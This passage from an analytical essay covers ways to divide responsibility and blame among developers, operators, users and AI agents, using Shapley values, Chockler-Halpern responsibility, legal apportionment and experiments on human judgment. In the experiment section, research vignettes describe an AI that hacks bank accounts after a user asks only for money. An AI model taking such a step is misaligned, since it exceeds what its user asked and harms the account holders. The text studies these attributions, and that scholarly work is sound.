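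Chockler and Halpern's measure also distinguishes redundant layers from necessary ones, which Shapley values can't do. Two layers each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if either alone is enough to produce an action, and 1 if both are needed. But degrees of responsibility don't sum to a fixed total, so they can't be used as percentages of a payment. They also apply only to events that either happen or don't, so for the hotel agent the analyst would need a cut-off such as "books a partner in at least half of runs". That cut-off gives training and the operator's line a degree of 1 each and the other two layers 0.

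There is some evidence that the measure matches people's judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group that had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgments better than both a simple counterfactual test and a model based on how far each member's count was from the right answer. The comparison didn't include the Shapley value, so it doesn't show whether the Shapley value or Chockler and Halpern's model would predict judgments better.

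Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected given what it knew. Suppose the operator thought there was an even chance that the model would ignore its line (responsibility 0) or that the line would be decisive (responsibility 1). The operator's degree of blame is then 0.5, even if the line turned out to be decisive.

### Using Shapley values to assign blame

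Measuring blame one party at a time fails when several parties could have prevented a harm only by acting together. Suppose, as in the earlier case of redundant layers, that a developer's list contains only partner hotels and an operator's prompt forbids any others. Neither company could have changed the outcome alone, so each could claim to be blameless. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first measure how blameworthy each group is for an outcome its members could have avoided together, then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. If the two companies had the same knowledge and faced the same costs, each would get half of the blame.

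*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib, applies the Shapley value to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have had a 20 percent chance of failing to stop car 1 and a 60 percent chance of failing to stop car 2. A crash happens only if neither car stops.

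Mu and Najib assume that any agent outside a coalition does whatever makes the bad outcome least likely, which here means braking. The probability of a crash is 12 percent if both cars brake, 20 percent if only car 1 does, 60 percent if only car 2 does, and 100 percent if neither does. Car 1's responsibility is (48 + 80)/2 = 64 points, and car 2's is (8 + 40)/2 = 24. The remaining 12 points were unavoidable and are assigned to neither car. Both cars did the same thing, but car 1 is more responsible because it had a better chance of stopping.

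If car 2 had perfect brakes and still didn't use them, its responsibility would rise from 24 points to 60, which seems right if responsibility depends on ability. The awkward consequence is that a company which gave its agent a reliable emergency stop, and then failed to use it, would get more of the responsibility than a company that never built one.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study a similar problem with incentives. They measure a team's total blame as the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve. They also propose that nobody should get more blame for behaving in a way that improves the result while everyone else's behaviour stays the same, a rule that the Shapley value breaks.

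In an invented example, a developer can supply a flexible or locked-down agent, and an operator can write a careful or careless prompt. The numbers are scores for how well the product works.

| | Careless prompt | Careful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent | 0 | 10 |
| Locked-down agent | 1 | 1 |

With a flexible agent and a careless prompt, the team scores 0, 10 points short of the best score. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 points of blame to the developer and 9.5 to the operator, who could have removed the whole shortfall by writing a careful prompt. If the developer switches to the locked-down agent, the score improves to 1, but the developer's blame rises to 4.5 points. A careful prompt no longer helps, so the developer and operator share the 9-point shortfall equally. A developer who expected careless operators would therefore have a reason to avoid the locked-down agent, even though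 it works better for them.

The developer gave up the chance of a 10, so the increase isn't obviously unfair. Leave-one-out avoids the increase, since the developer's blame falls from 1 to 0, but it leaves the remaining shortfall of 9 points unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the problem entirely while also assigning all the blame, treating equal contributors equally and giving no blame to those who contributed nothing. Their alternative weakens some of these requirements and assigns less blame in total.

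They also consider uncertain evidence. Their principle is that nobody should be blamed more just because the investigator doesn't fully know how everyone behaved. They call it Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An analyst could apply this to the hotel agent. With 100 runs per cell, a Shapley value has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Subtracting two standard errors from each layer's value gives training 13.2 points, the list order 9.2, the line 23.2 and the user's clause 3.2. That leaves 23.2 of the 72 points unassigned, which is reasonable if the shares will be used to punish someone.

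Responsibility can also depend on parts of a system that never acted. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) describes a train that passes one switch and then a second, which sends it onto an unfinished line. The first switch could have sent it to a third switch instead, but nobody knows what the third would have done. If the third would have helped avoid the accident, the first and second switches each get half the responsibility. If it would have sent the train onto the unfinished line, the first switch gets 1/6, the second gets 2/3 and the third gets 1/6. The same difficulty arises when an agent has a backup tool it didn't use or an approval step it skipped.

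In Baier and colleagues' work and in Mu and Najib's, "responsibility" measures who could have changed the outcome. Baier and colleagues state that their measure includes no moral considerations, and Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

### Knowledge, intention, duty and cost

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value may blame people more simply because they contributed more to a shared task. They also argue that blame should depend on what a party ought to have known. One reply is to build the missing considerations into the formula. Drawing on earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Qi and colleagues define the blameworthiness of an action a, compared with an alternative a′, as:

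δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}

They then multiply it by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the blame if the action saved effort or money:

DB(a, a′) = γ(a, a′) · δ(a, a′)

Before the discount for cost, this measure of blameworthiness is a leave-one-out effect that can't go below zero. If a partner booking counts as the harm, the operator's line has a δ of 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52. If partner hotels were much cheaper for the operator to deal with and the analyst set γ at 0.5, the operator's blameworthiness would fall to 0.26. The formula makes the allowance for cost explicit, but someone still has to decide how much harm a given saving can excuse.

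Qi and colleagues judge a party's knowledge by the standard it should have met. They consider an AI system that makes decisions when it is confident and refers the rest to a human. Suppose it makes a mistake on a case it should have referred, and the human would have made the same mistake. They still hold the AI and the designer of its referral mechanism responsible, even though referring the case would have changed nothing. Under the null player axiom, both would get a share of zero. Many people would probably agree with Qi and colleagues if an agent spent a customer's money without asking, even if the customer would have said yes.

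The baseline used to calculate a share can include a standard of duty. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, use Shapley values to divide responsibility for road crashes among vehicles, and test the method on simulations of three cases from the US road safety agency. They ask how the probability of a crash would change if some of the vehicles had taken the safest action available. A driver who was already doing the safest thing gets no responsibility, because replacing their action with the safest one changes nothing. This standard is demanding, since drivers aren't usually obliged to take the safest possible action. An analyst could compare each party with permitted conduct instead, but it would again be difficult to decide what the rules permitted.

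None of these formulas measures intention. The operator wrote its line to get more partner bookings, while the user added "without asking me" to save time. Swapping their motives would leave every cell of the hotel table unchanged, but it would change most people's view of who was to blame.

A share of credit measures contribution, not blame. It can still be useful evidence about blame, since it's hard to blame an operator for bookings that its line didn't affect. If an analyst combines knowledge, duty and cost into one number, it's hard to see which judgment produced the result. Reporting the measured contribution separately lets the parties argue about the rest openly.

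### Dividing damages in law

Courts face this problem when several people cause the same loss. Under the usual test, a defendant's conduct is a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. This is a leave-one-out test, and when either of two people's conduct would have been enough to cause the loss, it counts neither as a cause. A broader test, known as NESS, counts conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Mu and Najib use a version of NESS to identify who bears any responsibility before they calculate how much.

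Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, treat the division of damages as a cooperative game among tortfeasors (people who have committed a civil wrong). A group's value is the damage its members would have caused without the others. A judgment is acceptable if no group of tortfeasors can object to its share of the damages. Dehez and Ferey show that weighted Shapley values produce acceptable judgments, and that any acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights.

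Suppose the extra partner bookings cost customers €7,200, so each of the 72 points is worth €100. A party could reasonably object to paying more than the damage that would not have happened without it. It should also pay at least as much as the damage it would have caused alone, or the others would have a reason to object.

| Party | Least | Most | Equal weights | User not at fault | Operator also three times as much at fault as developer |
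|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €1,000 | €6,200 | €3,400 | €4,100 | €3,050 |
| Operator | €1,000 | €5,200 | €2,900 | €3,100 | €4,150 |
| User | €0 | €2,200 | €900 | €0 | €0 |

The equal-weight column is the ordinary Shapley division, with the developer paying for both training and the list order. Customers would bear €900 of their own loss. A court might well decide that asking an agent to be quick was not careless, and give the user no weight. The companies would then split all the effects that depended partly on the user's clause. If the court also found the operator three times as much at fault, the operator would pay more than the developer, although every measurement stayed the same.

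*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that this kind of weighting matches the approach of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the hotel case, causation sets the minimum and maximum for each payment, and fault determines where the payment falls between them. Ferey and Dehez also observe that courts do not always follow clear and consistent principles, so their model is weaker evidence of how courts actually reason than of how they could.

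Weights can divide only the effects that several parties produced together. The developer's list order added 10 points by itself, so the developer pays at least €1,000 whatever the weights are. But if ordering the list that way was lawful, a court might charge the developer nothing for it. The court therefore has to decide who committed a wrong before it divides the damages.

Even an agreed division may not determine what the customer can collect. PastPaperHero's *Causation in negligence*, a study guide to English law, explains that people who jointly cause an indivisible injury can be jointly and severally liable. The injured person may then recover the whole amount from any one of them. That defendant can seek contributions from the others, in amounts the court finds just and equitable. If the developer had gone bankrupt, for example, the operator could have to pay the full €7,200, whatever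 its Shapley value was.

### How people assign responsibility

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, shows how ordinary people divide responsibility between an AI and the people involved. In five online experiments, participants from the UK and the US read about an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it for money. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

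In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. In the second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user a causal rating of 82 and the AI 62.2. The gap in blame was wider, at 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. Ratings hardly differed between participants who read that the AI had chosen both the goal and the method and those who read that the user had set the goal.

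The ratings are not shares, because nobody asked participants to make them sum to 100. But we can make a rough Shapley calculation from their answers about what would have happened without each party, if we treat those answers as probabilities and assume that the hacking would not have happened with neither party involved. In the first experiment, participants put the chance of the loss at 38.3 percent without the user and 16.1 percent without the AI. The AI's Shapley value is therefore (38.3 + 83.9)/2 = 61 points, and the user's is (16.1 + 61.7)/2 = 39 points.

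| What the user did | Causal rating: AI | Causal rating: user | Shapley: AI | Shapley: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal (first experiment) | 80.4 | 42.2 | 61 | 39 |
| Set the goal (second experiment) | 79.5 | 50.9 | 61 | 39 |
| Set the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 51 | 49 |
| Set neither | 78.1 | 48.0 | 60 | 40 |

When the user set only the goal, the ratings and the Shapley values put the parties in the same order. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought removing either party would have made almost the same difference, so the Shapley values were nearly equal. They still rated the user as much more causal and blameworthy than the AI, so something other than contribution must explain the gap. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw an AI following orders as having little autonomy.

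Swapping the roles gives stronger evidence of this. In the third experiment, an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. The same calculation gives the human hacker 62 points and the AI 38, almost the same split between hacker and goal-setter as when the AI was the hacker. But participants gave the human hacker a causal rating of 92.7, compared with 79.5 for the AI hacker. They gave the AI that set the goal 27.4, compared with 50.9 for the human who set it. A Shapley division would be almost the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether a player is a person or a machine.

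The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In the version where the user had set only the goal, the developer had skipped proper safety tests. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of 81.8, the AI 73.3 and the user 38.1. The user's rating was 12.8 points lower than in the second experiment, a statistically significant drop, and the user's blame fell by a similar amount. The AI's causal rating fell by 6.2 points, which was not significant. In the version where the user had ordered the hacking, the developer had run the tests but ignored the results. Adding the developer to this version did not significantly change the user's or the AI's causal or blame ratings.

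The evidence that people shift responsibility from users to developers but not from machines to developers is weaker than it looks. The experiment found no significant difference between the drop in the user's responsibility rating and the drop in the AI's. The story had also changed in other ways. For example, the user now left the AI unsupervised, which might have been expected to raise the user's rating.

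A Shapley division splits a fixed total, so an added party's points have to come from the others. If the hacking needed both the user and the AI, each would get 50 of 100 points. If it also needed the developer's decision, and the analyst added that as a player, each of the three would get about 33. In the experiment, however, the combined causal ratings rose from 130 to 193, so participants mostly added responsibility and took away relatively little.

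The layers also don't include the AI as a separate party. In the hotel table, the agent's behaviour is the outcome being divided, and all 72 points go to things that people set. Participants who gave an AI 80 points for causing a loss might not accept a division that gave it none.

In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had set only the goal, the user's causal rating was 25, about half what it was when the AI was a single system. An ordinary Shapley division would also reduce the user's share, from a half to a third, if an analyst split the AI into two necessary parts. The Owen value would prevent this by keeping the two parts in one group. Participants had no such safeguard, so a company might be able to make a user look less responsible just by describing its product in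 more detail.
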